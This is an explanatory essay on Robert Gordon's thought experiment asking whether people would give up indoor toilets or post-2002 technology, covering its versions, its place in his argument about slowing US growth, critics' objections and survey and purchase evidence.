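# Robert Gordon's choice between indoor toilets and post-2002 technology

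## What does Gordon ask, and what is the answer meant to show?

The choice between indoor toilets and post-2002 technology is a thought experiment about economic growth. Robert J. Gordon, a macroeconomist at Northwestern University who studies long-run growth in the United States, asks people which of the two they would keep if they had to give up the other. He posed the question in talks and in a working paper in August 2012. He expects nearly everyone to keep the toilet, and he takes that answer as a sign that the inventions of the late nineteenth century improved ordinary life more than those of the early twenty-first. He uses it in a wider argument that American growth is slowing permanently.

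In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) asks readers to choose between two options. Option A includes running water, indoor toilets and the electronic technology of 2002, such as a Windows 98 laptop that can access Amazon, but nothing invented since. Option B includes everything invented up to 2012, including Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but no running water or indoor toilets. Choosing Option B means hauling water into the house and carrying the waste out. Using the toilet at 3am on a rainy night would require "a wet and perhaps muddy walk to the outhouse".

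Gordon writes that audiences tend to respond with "a guffaw, a chuckle", since Option A is so plainly the one they would pick. He thinks people laugh because they realize they have been trapped into admitting that one invention of the late nineteenth century matters more to them than the portable devices they depend on. He does not report how many people chose each option. In a footnote he adds that he has not tried the question on a roomful of 15-year-olds. He says they could not imagine a world without Facebook, but they could not imagine life without running water and bathrooms either. The footnote is partly a joke, but the answer must depend on how well people can picture what they are giving up.

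Gordon divides the period since 1750 into three industrial revolutions, and the toilet and the iPad come from different ones. The first, from about 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and railroads. The second, from about 1870 to 1900, produced electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing, and Gordon ranks it above the other two. The third began around 1960 with commercial computers and continues through the web and mobile phones.

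Few people in Gordon's audiences had ever lived without plumbing, so his argument relies heavily on figures that show what it replaced. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, or about 0.4 miles and 190 pounds of water a day. Gordon takes the annual figures from a history of housework by Susan Strasser, who drew on an 1886 survey by the North Carolina Farmers' Alliance. The housewife used the water for laundry, cooking and indoor chamber pots, then had to haul the dirty water back out. In Gordon's view, no event did more to liberate women than the arrival of running water and indoor plumbing in American cities between 1890 and 1930.

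Running water and treatment plants also improved health by largely eliminating water-borne diseases. Life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. Gordon credits refrigeration, food regulation and the disappearance of horses from the streets as well. Oddly, his wording of the choice leaves out these health gains and mentions only drudgery and a wet walk to the toilet as the drawbacks of Option B.

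Gordon's larger claim is that changes like the arrival of running water could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to the 550 miles an hour of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners have since flown slightly slower to save fuel. Indoor temperature, which used to swing between freezing and stifling, settled at 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. Gordon argues that what remained after 1970 was second-round improvement, such as replacing window air conditioners with central ones.

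The argument involves two economic measures. Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, which Gordon calculates for the whole economy, including government. Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. In an example from Equitable Growth's *How much is the Internet worth to the average American?*, a buyer pays $3 for a coffee they value at $5, which leaves $2 of surplus. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard total of a country's output, excludes that $2, and so does any productivity figure based on GDP. Someone who chooses the toilet is judging what it is worth to them, and most of that worth is surplus, because a water bill is small compared with what most households would pay to avoid using an outhouse.

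### Earlier and later versions

The choice began as a reply to an argument about consumer surplus. In 2000, near the end of the dot-com boom, many commentators ranked computers and the Internet equal to or above the great inventions of the past. Gordon (2000) disagreed in *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions*. He compared the new technology with five clusters of inventions from 1860 to 1900: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and petroleum, communication and entertainment, and plumbing with urban sanitation. Outside durable goods manufacturing, he found no sign that computers had sped up productivity growth beyond what the extra spending on equipment would explain.

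An obvious objection was that the statistics leave out much of what computers do for people. Gordon accepted that personal computers and the Internet had created consumer surplus, but answered that most of the great inventions had too, and that statisticians had probably missed even more of it in the past. As evidence, he imagined two polls. One would ask Houston residents whether they would choose air conditioning or the Internet if they could have only one, and the other would ask people in Minneapolis to choose between indoor plumbing and the Internet. He called thought experiments like these "convincing evidence" but did not state the answers.

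The choice of cities presumably tilted the polls in Gordon's favor, given Houston's summers and Minneapolis's winters. Elsewhere in the paper he is more cautious, saying only that consumers "probably" value the air conditioner above the Internet, at least in the southern half of the country. He also supported his reply with data on industry output. Computers are used most heavily in industries such as wholesale trade, finance and business services, which sell mainly to other businesses. If computers had raised those industries' output in ways that statisticians missed, the benefit should have appeared in the measured output of their customers, but he could not find it there outside durable manufacturing.

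By 2012 the question had changed in a way that is easy to miss.

| Version | With the older invention | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, 2000 | Air conditioning | The Internet |
| Minneapolis, 2000 | Indoor plumbing | The Internet |
| Working paper, 2012 | Running water, indoor toilets and the technology of 2002 | Everything up to 2012, without running water or indoor toilets |
| TED talk, 2013 | Running water, indoor toilets and everything up to ten years earlier | Everything up to the day before, without plumbing |

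In Minneapolis, the choice was between the toilet and the whole Internet. In 2012, Option A includes both the toilet and the Internet of 2002, with e-mail, web search and online shopping, and gives up only what the next ten years added. This makes Option A much easier to choose. It also narrows what the choice can show, because a person who picks Option A in 2012 might still have picked the Internet over plumbing in 2000. In the paper, Gordon carefully describes the comparison as one between the inventions of the second industrial revolution and the part of the third that came after 2002.

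The best-known version comes from a TED conference talk in February 2013. In *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, Gordon (2013) moves the cut-off to "10 years ago", so the option with indoor toilets also includes Google, Amazon and Wikipedia. The other option includes everything "invented to yesterday", such as Facebook and the iPhone, but people who choose it must use an outhouse and carry in their water. The audience laughed when he announced an option A and an option B, before he had described either. He then brought up Hurricane Sandy, the storm of October 2012, which he said caused many people "to lose the 20th century" for days, leaving them without electricity, running water, heating, gasoline or a charge for their iPhones. The iPhones complicate the comparison a little, since the newer technology cannot run without the older. Gordon had made the same point in 2000, noting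 that the computer and the Internet required the prior invention of electricity.

Retellings often alter Gordon's terms. Bangor Daily News' *Are the best years of economic growth behind us* (2015) quotes the talk accurately, but the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* changes Option B to everything invented *after* 2002, which, read literally, leaves the chooser without electricity. MacSurfer's *Your iPhone or Your Toilet* (2013), a report from the conference, has people give up plumbing, electricity, dishwashers and cars in return for the last decade's inventions. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Farewell to Growth* reduces the choice to an iPad or indoor toilets. Gordon's own wording is fairer to the new technology than the Bush Center's or MacSurfer's, because choosing Option B means giving up only the plumbing.

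Many readers know Gordon through his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which expands the argument to nearly eight hundred pages. The book covers the same history, and an edited extract, *The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016), describes a revolution after the Civil War that freed Americans from manual labor and household drudgery. It is unconfirmed whether the book includes the toilet choice. *Toilet or the iPhone*, a notice of the book in The National Interest, compares the two inventions just after recommending the TED talk as a shorter route to the argument, so the comparison more likely comes from the talk than from the book. The 2012 paper and the 2013 talk are therefore the sources to cite for the choice.

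### The choice within the argument of 2012

The working paper presents the choice between two sets of productivity figures. The first set shows that American labor productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, 1.4 percent from 1972 to 1996, 2.5 percent from 1996 to 2004, and 1.3 percent from 2004 to 2012. Gordon attributes the growth before 1972 mainly to the second industrial revolution and its spin-offs, and the slowdown that followed to their exhaustion. He credits the Internet, the web and e-commerce with the revival that began in 1996. On this account, the earlier inventions kept productivity growing quickly for 81 years, compared with eight for the Internet.

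The date in the question matters because the slow years from 2004 to 2012 fall almost exactly within the decade that Option B adds. Gordon argues that by 2002 e-commerce had arrived and computers had replaced most of the clerical labor they were going to replace. In his account, the next decade brought smaller devices that did familiar things. The iPod replaced the CD Walkman, and the smartphone replaced the plain cellphone and some of the uses of the laptop. People adopted these devices eagerly, but as new ways to consume, at leisure and on the job, rather than as machines that did their work for them. The audience's laughter is supposed to match the statistics, but whether a preference for the toilet is evidence of a slowdown is disputed.

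In the second set of figures, Gordon converts growth rates into levels. He asks how much an hour of work would have produced in 2012, in 2005 dollars, if productivity had stayed on one of its earlier trends.

- On the 1972–96 trend, an hour would have produced $49.60.
- The actual figure was $53.90, which is $4.30 or about 9 percent higher. He treats this difference as the contribution of the Internet revival.
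- On the faster 1948–72 trend, an hour would have produced $83.20, which is $33.60 or about 68 percent above the first figure. (The text of the paper has 69 percent at one point, but the division that follows uses 68.)

Nine is about 13 percent of 68, so by this measure computers and the Internet made up for roughly an eighth of what the economy lost when the gains from the second industrial revolution ran out.

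The result assumes that the earlier inventions caused the fast growth of 1948–72, a condition Gordon states himself ("to the extent that"). It also depends on using 1948–72 as the trend. Productivity grew unusually fast in those years, even by the standards of his long first period; the dollar figures imply about 2.7 percent a year. If it had grown after 1972 at 2.3 percent, the average for 1891–1972, an hour of work in 2012 would have produced about $71, and the Internet revival would have recovered about a fifth of the gap. That share is still small and would not have changed Gordon's mind, but the 13 percent figure comes from the comparison least favorable to computers.

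To turn this argument into a forecast, Gordon adds six "headwinds", forces that he expects to hold back American incomes whatever inventors do: an aging population, stalled educational attainment, rising inequality, globalization, the cost of dealing with energy and the environment, and household and government debt. The economist William Nordhaus, a classmate of Gordon's at MIT, reviewed the 2016 book in The New York Review of Books and also attributed its pessimism to both the headwinds and the changes that can happen only once.

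The 2012 paper's forecast of slow growth comes almost entirely from subtracting the headwinds, and this subtraction does not depend on the toilet comparison. Gordon starts by assuming, generously in his own opinion, that innovation will keep raising output per person by 1.8 percent a year, as in 1987–2007. Retiring baby boomers lower this to 1.6 percent and education to 1.4. Inequality lowers it to 0.9 for the bottom 99 percent of the income distribution, globalization to 0.7, energy taxes to 0.5, and the repayment of debt to 0.2, by which point the figure refers to growth in what those households can consume. He admits that he picked 0.2 percent for "shock value", because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700, and says that any number below 1 percent would mark an epochal decline.

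In his TED talk, Gordon reaches the same 0.2 percent differently. He counts only four headwinds (demographics, education, debt and inequality), which reduce growth from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. He tells the audience that even 0.8 percent requires future inventions as important as those of the past 150 years. He predicts that they will be less important, which accounts for the rest of the drop. He makes this prediction less than half a minute after asking the audience to choose between the iPhone and the toilet.

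## Does preferring the toilet show that innovation has slowed?

Gordon offers the choice as an illustration and leaves much of the reasoning to his audience. Written out, the argument from the toilet to slow growth runs as follows:

1. Nearly everyone prefers Option A.
2. So one invention of the late nineteenth century is worth more to people than everything invented between 2002 and 2012.
3. So innovation is weaker than it used to be.
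4. So the economy will grow more slowly.

In the 2012 paper, Gordon infers only the second claim directly from the audience's laughter, and relies mainly on productivity figures for the rest of his argument. Some readers took the toilet example as evidence for the whole argument. *Mr. Bad Example* (2012), a post on a blog that the economist Michael Munger shared with a co-author, mocks the reasoning with "Case closed. We are all doomed".

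Few of the critics doubt that people would choose Option A and keep the toilet. They dispute what that preference shows about the pace of innovation. In *Indoor Plumbing Is an Amazing Invention* (2012), the journalist Matthew Yglesias calls the choice a "very persuasive" observation about consumer surplus, but calls Gordon's claims about future growth "not-particularly-persuasive".

### What does the chooser give up?

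Taken literally, Option A rules out everything invented since 2002, including medicines, surgical methods and industrial processes. But the only new things Gordon names are Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, and his audiences were probably thinking of those. Someone who depends on a drug developed in 2006 would have a good reason to put up with the outhouse. The audiences' laughter is therefore evidence that people value plumbing above recent gadgets, which is a narrower claim than Gordon needs.

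Gordon's best reply is that adding the medicines would change little. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he dates antibiotics, the polio vaccine, chemotherapy and radiation to 1940–1980, and describes the newer cancer drugs as treating rare cancers at prices no insurance system can afford. He also says that life expectancy rose twice as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second (in 2012 he had said three times). *Economic Growth from Technical Advance*, a review of his 2016 book on the economics blog Digitopoly, argues that he covers medicine too thinly to be so confident, because he does not survey cancer treatment, medical devices or bioengineering. But the wording of the choice also leaves out the health benefits of clean water, which for most people are probably larger than those of drugs developed since 2002. Most people might well still choose the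 toilet if both options were described more fully.

It is also unclear whether anyone else gives up the toilet. Gordon tells "you" to haul the water, which suggests that one household loses its plumbing while others keep theirs. Its members could still use the toilets at work. Their neighbors' sewage would still go to a treatment plant, so they would keep much of their protection from disease. If a whole society gave up plumbing, cities would have to remove the waste of millions of people by hand, and epidemics would probably return.

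Giving up the newer technology alone can be worse than giving it up along with everyone else. In *Plumbing vs Internet, Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls that by 2005 teachers required Internet access for college classes without hesitation. By 2015 even Gwern's relatives who avoided the Internet depended on other people to use it for them. A person who went back to the technology of 2002 alone would have the same trouble, because much of what they used then, such as shop counters and paper forms, is gone. Those would return if everyone went back together.

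People are likely to favor Option A more strongly when all of society makes the sacrifice. Gordon wants to determine what inventions are worth to a whole economy, so the social version of the choice is the right one for his purpose. His wording, with its wet walk to the outhouse, describes the individual version. This probably makes his case look weaker than it is, but it also means that his audiences were not answering the question he needed answered.

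Plumbing also depends on a network. *Of outhouses and automobiles* (2013) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who points out that an indoor toilet needs either electricity and a nearby well or a public water system with enough pressure. A household without these cannot get a working toilet just by buying one, so what poor families buy may not show what they prefer.

*Mr. Bad Example* raises a different difficulty by imagining a society with today's Internet but no running water. In its account, inventing running water would take little time ("An hour? A day?"), and people would then pay for the pipes through an online fundraiser. The post is right that the inventing would be quick, but too optimistic about the building. As Gordon notes in 2014, the Romans had running water, and American cities between 1870 and 1930 needed political will and public money. He says some of the main sources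 of progress in this period "were not new inventions at all".

That answers the joke but weakens Gordon's own argument. If most of the value of plumbing came from sixty years of public construction, preferring the toilet is poor evidence of how inventive the late nineteenth century was, and might equally show that governments then were better at building things.

### Sixty years against ten

The technologies in the two options also had different amounts of time to spread. Sewers took about sixty years to reach American city homes, and Gordon allows the second industrial revolution a century to have its main effects. The goods that Option B adds had at most ten years, and the iPad had two. In *Economic returns from the internet*, Wei reports a version of this objection from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks the third industrial revolution has not yet had comparable time to produce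 results.

An example with invented numbers shows why time matters. Suppose plumbing is worth $12,000 a year to a household and took six decades to spread, while the new goods of 2002–2012 are worth $3,000 a year and took one decade. Suppose also that each of the other four clusters of great inventions in Gordon's 2000 paper was worth as much as plumbing and spread over the same six decades.

| | Yearly value to a household | Decades to spread | Value gained per decade |
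|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing alone | $12,000 | 6 | $2,000 |
| New goods of 2002–2012 | $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 |
| All five older clusters | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 |

This household keeps its plumbing because $12,000 is more than $3,000, but it gained value faster from the new goods than from plumbing. Gordon's audiences could therefore prefer the toilet even if a recent decade added more value than plumbing did in an average decade.

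Gordon's reply is in the last row of the table. Plumbing did not arrive alone. He stresses in 2014 that electricity, running water, motor vehicles and the rest hardly existed in 1880 and were nearly complete in urban America by 1929. On these numbers the older inventions together delivered more than three times as much per decade as the new goods. This seems to me<br>

a strong reply, but its strength comes from electricity, cars and the rest, and Gordon's question was only about plumbing. He also argues that computers delivered their follow-up improvements much faster than the earlier inventions did, so that more time would not add much. That is a forecast, and the choice cannot support it.

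Growth rates also complicate the question, because economists measure growth in proportion to what already exists. Gordon made this point in 2000, borrowing it from the economist Jack Triplett. An economy with 10 products grows by 10 percent when it invents one more, but an economy with 100 products must invent 10 to grow as fast. American output in 2000 was more than 40 times what it had been in 1880, and Gordon doubted that Americans were inventing 40 times as many products.

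Suppose the household's whole standard of living was worth $20,000 a year when plumbing was spreading and $200,000 in 2002. Plumbing then added $2,000 a decade, or 10 percent, and the new goods added $3,000, or 1.5 percent, so growth slowed even though the dollar gain was larger. If the standard of living had risen only to $25,000 by 2002, the same $3,000 would have been a 12 percent gain, and growth would have sped up. The household prefers the toilet in both cases, so its preference doesn't show whether growth slowed. That preference compares only two levels of well-being, while a growth rate also depends on the starting level and the time taken.

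Economists explain why water is cheaper than diamonds, even though water is vital, by separating the total value of a good from the value of one more unit. A person who already has plenty of water will pay little for another gallon. Gordon's choice involves losing all of a household's plumbing, so it reveals plumbing's total value. A commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education puts the cost of plumbing at about $10,000 for fixtures and pipes that mostly last 15 years or more, plus less than $100 a month for water. That comes to under $1,900 a year, probably far less than the total value of plumbing to most households. But almost no American household was gaining its first toilet in 2012, so the plumbing still being added was more like a second bathroom.

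Gordon's thesis is that the gain from plumbing could happen only once. As he wrote in 2014, "Something cannot be more than 100 percent of itself." He can say that he is comparing the whole gain from plumbing with the whole gain from the new devices, which is fair in principle. But the loss from giving up plumbing in 2012 is probably larger than the gain from getting it in 1900, because people have since arranged their working days around it and built apartment towers, where families have nowhere to put an outhouse.

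Gordon is also inconsistent, because he judges plumbing by its total benefit but electronic data by the benefit of one more unit. In 2014 he argues that as data becomes costless, "its marginal benefit quickly approaches zero". Tap water is nearly costless too, and one more gallon adds almost no benefit, so plumbing would look just as unimpressive by that measure.

### What GDP misses

The toilet choice is most useful in a dispute about measurement. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, so free encyclopedias and maps add little to it, however much people use them. Optimists about technology argue that official figures therefore understate recent progress. If they are right, some of the productivity slowdown may be a measurement error.

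Gordon answers that GDP has missed vast amounts of consumer surplus since the first industrial revolution. His favorite example in 2014 was the replacement of horses by motor vehicles between 1900 and 1930. GDP included the cars, but not the benefit of streets free of manure. It also left out much of the value of electric light and running water. He had asked the plumbing question in 2000 to make the same point.

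An oddity in the 2012 paper supports him. Output per person grew slowly from 1906 to 1928, just when electricity, cars and plumbing were reaching city homes. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suggests that the measurements may be wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the reply achieves. In the 2014 figures, productivity growth fell from 2.36 percent a year before 1972 to 1.59 percent after, a drop of 0.77 points. Write *m*₁ for the growth that statisticians missed each year before 1972 and *m*₂ for what they missed each year after. Then:

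True slowdown = 0.77 + *m*₁ − *m*₂

The slowdown disappears only if *m*₂, the growth statisticians missed in the later period, exceeds *m*₁, the growth they missed in the earlier one, by at least 0.77 points. If they missed more in the earlier period, the true slowdown is worse than the official one. Critics who cite free digital goods to explain away the slowdown therefore need to show that missing growth has increased by at least that much.

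However, Gordon has not shown that it decreased. The toilet choice gives a rough idea of plumbing's total value, while *m*₁ is an annual rate. Also, most city homes had plumbing by 1929, so plumbing can account for little of what statisticians missed in cities between then and 1972.

The reply does not help explain the most recent slowdown, because Americans had indoor toilets both before and after productivity growth roughly halved in 2004. For this slowdown, critics have to compare the growth that GDP missed after 2004 with what it missed in the previous eight years. They have a better case for these years because free digital services spread quickly after 2004, but they would still need to find about 1.2 percentage points of extra missing growth a year. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) still considered mismeasurement as an alternative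 explanation, while attributing part of the slowdown to the maturity of information technology.

Yglesias objects to combining the two kinds of evidence. He would give up his toaster, microwave, coffee machine and even his "beloved immersion blender" before Wikipedia, yet small appliances support a much larger industry of factories, shops and jobs. He says that what people would hate to lose and what adds to GDP are "just different things". Gordon made a similar distinction in 2000 between consumer welfare and productivity. His forecast is about measured output and income, while a preference for the toilet is evidence about welfare, so he could not use even a perfect poll to predict how fast GDP will grow.

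### From weaker innovation to slower growth

The economist John Cochrane, responding to the 2012 paper, distinguishes changes in the level of income from changes in its growth rate. An income of $100,000 that grows at 2 percent a year reaches $738,000 after a century. A policy that cuts the level by 20 percent delays reaching that amount by about a decade. Halving the growth rate to 1 percent leaves income at about $300,000 after a century. Cochrane thinks that Gordon's headwinds mostly affect the level, and that long-run growth depends on how quickly people find and adopt new ideas.

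The Internet could matter more than its users' preferences imply, because people choosing between a toilet and a tablet have no reason to count the value of discoveries it helps others make sooner. Cochrane's "pet theory" is that the printing press was the defining innovation of modern growth, because it let a doctor learn from trials run by another doctor a thousand miles away. He thinks the Internet has done the same, and cites Gordon's own paper, which reached readers within a week when it would once have taken months. Cochrane admits that he may be wrong, and the productivity figures up to 2013 gave his theory little support. He also warns that GDP data cannot be used to distinguish a change in level from a change in growth for several decades, which is a serious problem for conclusions about the years after 2004 but a smaller one for Gordon's claim about 1972.

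David Henderson (Econlib, 2012) complains that Gordon is "way too certain". He allows that Gordon could be right, but says nobody knows what future innovations will be, and they may not even be machines. He reckons that if cities charged for road use and allowed shared taxis, and this saved the average American 20 hours a year in traffic, the gain would be like a one-time rise of 1 percent in GDP. The Digitopoly review of Gordon's 2016 book makes the related criticism that the book's own history is full of technical advances that few people expected. In *Is Growth Over?* (2012), Krugman accepts Gordon's three revolutions but calls his technological pessimism wrong.

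Gordon answered in 2014 that people can foresee more than his critics think. Jules Verne described cars with gas combustion engines in 1863. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted air conditioning and refrigerators, along with strawberries the size of baseballs. The New York World's Fair of 1939–40 displayed the television and superhighways of the next two decades. But Gordon conceded that the fair contained no hint of the computer. A visitor who took it as a complete guide to the future would have missed the third industrial revolution, which is the kind of mistake Henderson has in mind.

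His other answer, which changes the argument, is more effective. In a 2013 conference paper, Gordon called the phrase "faltering innovation" in his 2012 subtitle a "self-inflicted wound". By 2014 he said he did not need to predict a decline in innovation, because the slowdown had already happened in 1972. He reached 0.2 percent with the same four headwinds as in his TED talk, but he now subtracted the last 0.6 points because productivity had grown more slowly since 1972, not because he expected future inventions to be less important.

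Gordon's further claim that none of his critics have denied that the headwinds are formidable is not quite right, because Henderson had granted only the aging of the population. Henderson doubted that more college would make people more productive, saw little basis for projecting the rise in inequality forward, and argued that cheap imports make Americans better off. The new version also still depends partly on a forecast of innovation, since a third of the total subtraction assumes that the next forty years will be no better than the last forty.

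Gordon does not repeat the choice in the 2014 paper. His calculation does not depend on it, so he would have arrived at 0.2 percent even if every audience had chosen Option B.

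## What do people choose when they are surveyed or spend their own money?

Nobody appears to have put Gordon's 2012 wording to a representative sample. The closest test comes from *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018), in which three economists set out to measure the consumer surplus of digital goods and included toilets for comparison. In 2017 they surveyed 503 American adults using best-worst scaling, a method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst of a few options.

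Each screen showed three losses lasting a year, and the respondent picked the worst and the least bad. A screen might combine losing Facebook, losing television and earning $500 less. The losses were 19 digital goods, six other goods and nine pay cuts, from $1 to $20,000. After ten or eleven screens, the researchers had enough answers to estimate a score for every loss. They set the mildest loss, a year without WhatsApp, at zero, and worse losses scored below zero. They used the pay cuts to convert the scores into dollars.

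Having no toilets at home came out as the worst loss of all, worse even than the largest pay cut.

| Loss for one year | Score | Implied value | Share who would keep toilets instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilets at home | −4.331 | $346,345 | |
| All Internet | −3.373 | $9,694 | 72% |
| Personal computers | −2.870 | $1,483 | 81% |
| Search engines | −2.610 | $564 | 85% |
| Smartphone | −2.542 | $437 | 86% |
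| Facebook | −1.654 | $16 | 94% |
| Twitter | −0.621 | $0.34 | 98% |

The last column is not in the study, but it follows from the logit model that the researchers used. In that model, the chance that someone finds one loss worse than another depends only on the gap between the two scores. For toilets and the Internet the gap is 0.958, so:

Share keeping toilets = 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.958) ≈ 0.72

Seventy-two percent is a clear majority, but far from the unanimity that the laughter of Gordon's audiences suggested. Some of the other 28 percent probably clicked at random, which pulls the estimated shares toward one half.

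The survey asked people to give up more than Gordon does, because most of the digital goods they would hate to lose predate 2002 and remain available under Option A. Respondents rated the loss of each of search engines, e-mail, personal computers and television as worse than the loss of the smartphone. Losing the whole Internet also means losing nearly everything that Facebook, Twitter and a modern smartphone can do. If 72 percent would give up the Internet to keep their toilets, the share choosing Option A should be higher, at least as far as digital goods are concerned.

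It is hard to say how much higher, because Option B offers the new goods as a package. The implied values of the smartphone, streaming, social networks and ride-hailing add up to less than $500 a year. But people who lose only Facebook can move to Instagram, and in a separate test the researchers found that Facebook users who also used Instagram or YouTube were more willing to give up Facebook. Losing all of these goods together would therefore be worse than the sum suggests, but it would have to be about forty times worse to match the $20,000 pay cut, which respondents still rated as milder than losing their toilets.

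The $346,345 estimate deserves little trust. The researchers got it by extending their curve far beyond the largest pay cut they offered, and few Americans earn enough to lose that much in a year. The curve is unreliable even within the range they tested. Respondents barely distinguished a pay cut of $5,000 (−3.382) from one of $20,000 (−3.540), and the curve converts the $5,000 cut into $10,024. The dollar values also depend on the method. When the researchers asked other people whether they would give up search engines for a stated payment, the median value was $17,530 a year, compared with $564 in the table. The two methods ranked most goods in the same order, so the ranking is safer to use than the dollar values.

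The question about toilets was hypothetical, and the researchers showed how much this can matter. They offered Facebook users money to quit for a month and told one group that they would enforce the choice of one person in every 200. In 2016 the median user in that group wanted $48.49, compared with $13.80 among users who knew the question was hypothetical. In 2017 the figures were $37.76 and $9.18. Hypothetical answers understated Facebook's value by a factor of about four. If people understated the Internet's value by as much, but did not understate the value of toilets, the share keeping toilets would fall from 72 to about 64 percent on the study's own curve.

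Other features of the survey favor the Internet. Respondents came from an online panel, and Brynjolfsson, Gannamaneni and Eggers describe its quotas in slides for a 2017 talk as representing American Internet users, who presumably value the Internet more than other people do. Respondents also imagined losing only their toilets, whereas Option B takes away running water as well. The list did not include air conditioning, so the survey cannot test Gordon's guess about Houston.

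The scores measure how much a typical respondent would miss something, which can be very different from how important an invention is. Respondents rated a year without airline travel as slightly less bad than a year without breakfast cereal, probably because many had no flights planned. Wikipedia also scored below cereal. Gordon counts the jet airliner among the great advances in travel, so he could not use the toilet's rank to show the importance of older inventions without explaining why air travel ranked so low.

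### Phones without toilets

Purchases might be better evidence than surveys because buyers give up real money. *The Post-Productive Economy*, which Kevin Kelly posted on his blog, The Technium, in January 2013, relies on purchases. Kelly had stayed with farming families in remote parts of Yunnan, in southwestern China. Their three-story houses were larger than most middle-class American homes but had no running water, grid electricity or toilets, not even outhouses. Yet the farmers and their children all had cell phones, which they charged from solar panels, and accounts on the Chinese versions of Twitter and Facebook.

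Kelly concluded that these families had chosen Option B, along with millions and perhaps billions of people elsewhere in Asia, Africa and South America. He called "connection before plumbing" an almost universal choice. He argued that poverty did not explain the choice, at least in Yunnan, because a family that could build such a house could have built an outhouse.

Gordon replied in a letter that Kelly added to the essay. He wrote that cell phones are cheap, while a toilet is useless until public pipes bring fresh water and carry away sewage. He thought Kelly's worse mistake was misreading the choice, since Option A already includes the standard cell phone, which existed in 1992. Gordon said poor people in China were using those phones, not iPhones, so he called Yunnan an "irrelevant detour".

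Gordon is right about prices. His question is about how much the two things are worth, and purchases show only whether each is worth more to the buyer than its price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toilet is worth $5,000 to a family but would cost $8,000 to install, pipes included, while a phone is worth $300 and costs $100. The family would buy the phone and not the toilet, but if it were offered one of the two for free, it would take the toilet.

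He did not respond to the point about the outhouse, which needs no pipes. It is fair to ask why the Yunnan families had no outhouse, but the question doesn't help Kelly much. People who choose Option B still have an outhouse, so the families were living with less than Option B provides. They could evidently afford both an outhouse and a phone, so they gave up nothing for the phone. Their decision not to build an outhouse showed that they put little value on having one.

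Gordon's claim about the phones is weaker, because he offered no evidence for it and the social networks Kelly described did not exist in 2002. Still, the farmers were choosing between a phone and no phone. Much of the benefit of a first phone comes from calling people far away, which a 2002 phone could do.

A reader of ICTworks, a site about technology in developing countries, pointed out something both men had missed: decisions are made by individuals within a household, and a man may decide against a toilet while a woman hauls the water and empties the chamber pot. This complicates Kelly's account of what "the farmers" chose. It should have appealed to Gordon, who stresses how much labor plumbing spared women.

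Kelly thought that unconnected computers had changed little and that the third industrial revolution was the networking of everything, so he dated its start to the arrival of the commercial Internet instead of 1960. Gordon replied that the second industrial revolution had already connected American homes. Virtually no house was connected to anything in 1870, but by 1929 nearly every urban home had electricity, gas, telephone, water and sewer lines.

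What Kelly saw is common. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 84 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, including 57 percent in low-income countries. According to the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025), only 58 percent of people had safely managed sanitation in 2024, meaning a toilet that they don't share with other households and whose waste is safely treated or disposed of. If we ignore the differences in year and age group between these estimates, at least 26 percent of people must have a phone but no such toilet.

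The gap nearly disappears with a lower standard for toilets. Another 24 percent of people have what the programme calls basic sanitation, a decent private toilet without safe handling of waste. Together the two groups make up 82 percent, almost the same as the share with phones. Four percent, or 354 million people, defecate in the open. None of these categories matches Gordon's indoor toilet, because a well-built pit latrine in the yard can qualify for either of the two better categories.

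Phones are an equally poor match for the technology of Option B. The ITU notes in *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) that some people use their phones only for calls. In Africa, 66 percent of people owned a phone that year but only 36 percent were online, so at least 30 percent owned a phone but did not use the Internet.

Even perfect figures would show only what people have, which depends on prices and on whether anyone has laid a sewer. Toilets have been spreading along with phones. Between 2015 and 2024, 1.2 billion people gained safely managed sanitation, and the number defecating in the open fell by 429 million. Phones may have arrived first simply because companies can put up masts faster than cities can lay sewers.

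### Has the answer changed since 2000?

Gwern quotes Kelly with approval, but had come to prefer the Internet some years before Kelly wrote. In 2000 Gwern agreed with Gordon and would have kept the plumbing. Gwern had spent months in total without it on Boy Scout trips, while camping and during power outages, and dial-up Internet was good mainly for browsing random websites and talking about anime. By 2005 Gwern had broadband, bought from Amazon and edited Wikipedia, and was unsure but leaned toward the Internet. By 2010 there was "no question" that the Internet would win.

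Gwern is answering the question of 2000, though. Choosing Option B requires valuing what was added after 2002 above plumbing, not just preferring the whole Internet to plumbing. Gwern probably comes close to this, having reckoned in 2000 that daily life would be much the same without the Internet, but few people can have gained so much from the following decade. Gwern thinks that by 2013 anyone leading a normal life would have been a fool to pick plumbing, but on the 2017 scores about 72 percent of the Americans surveyed would pick it.

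No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Gordon's choice. The nearest is a British poll of 2,000 people, which ISPreview's *Zen Internet Survey Claims Brits Prioritise WiFi Over Basic Household Needs* (2026) describes. In it, 36 percent said they would go without hot water rather than lose the Internet, and 32 percent would give up heating in winter. A broadband company paid for the poll, and hot water is much easier to replace than a toilet. ("Boil the kettle," one reader advised.)

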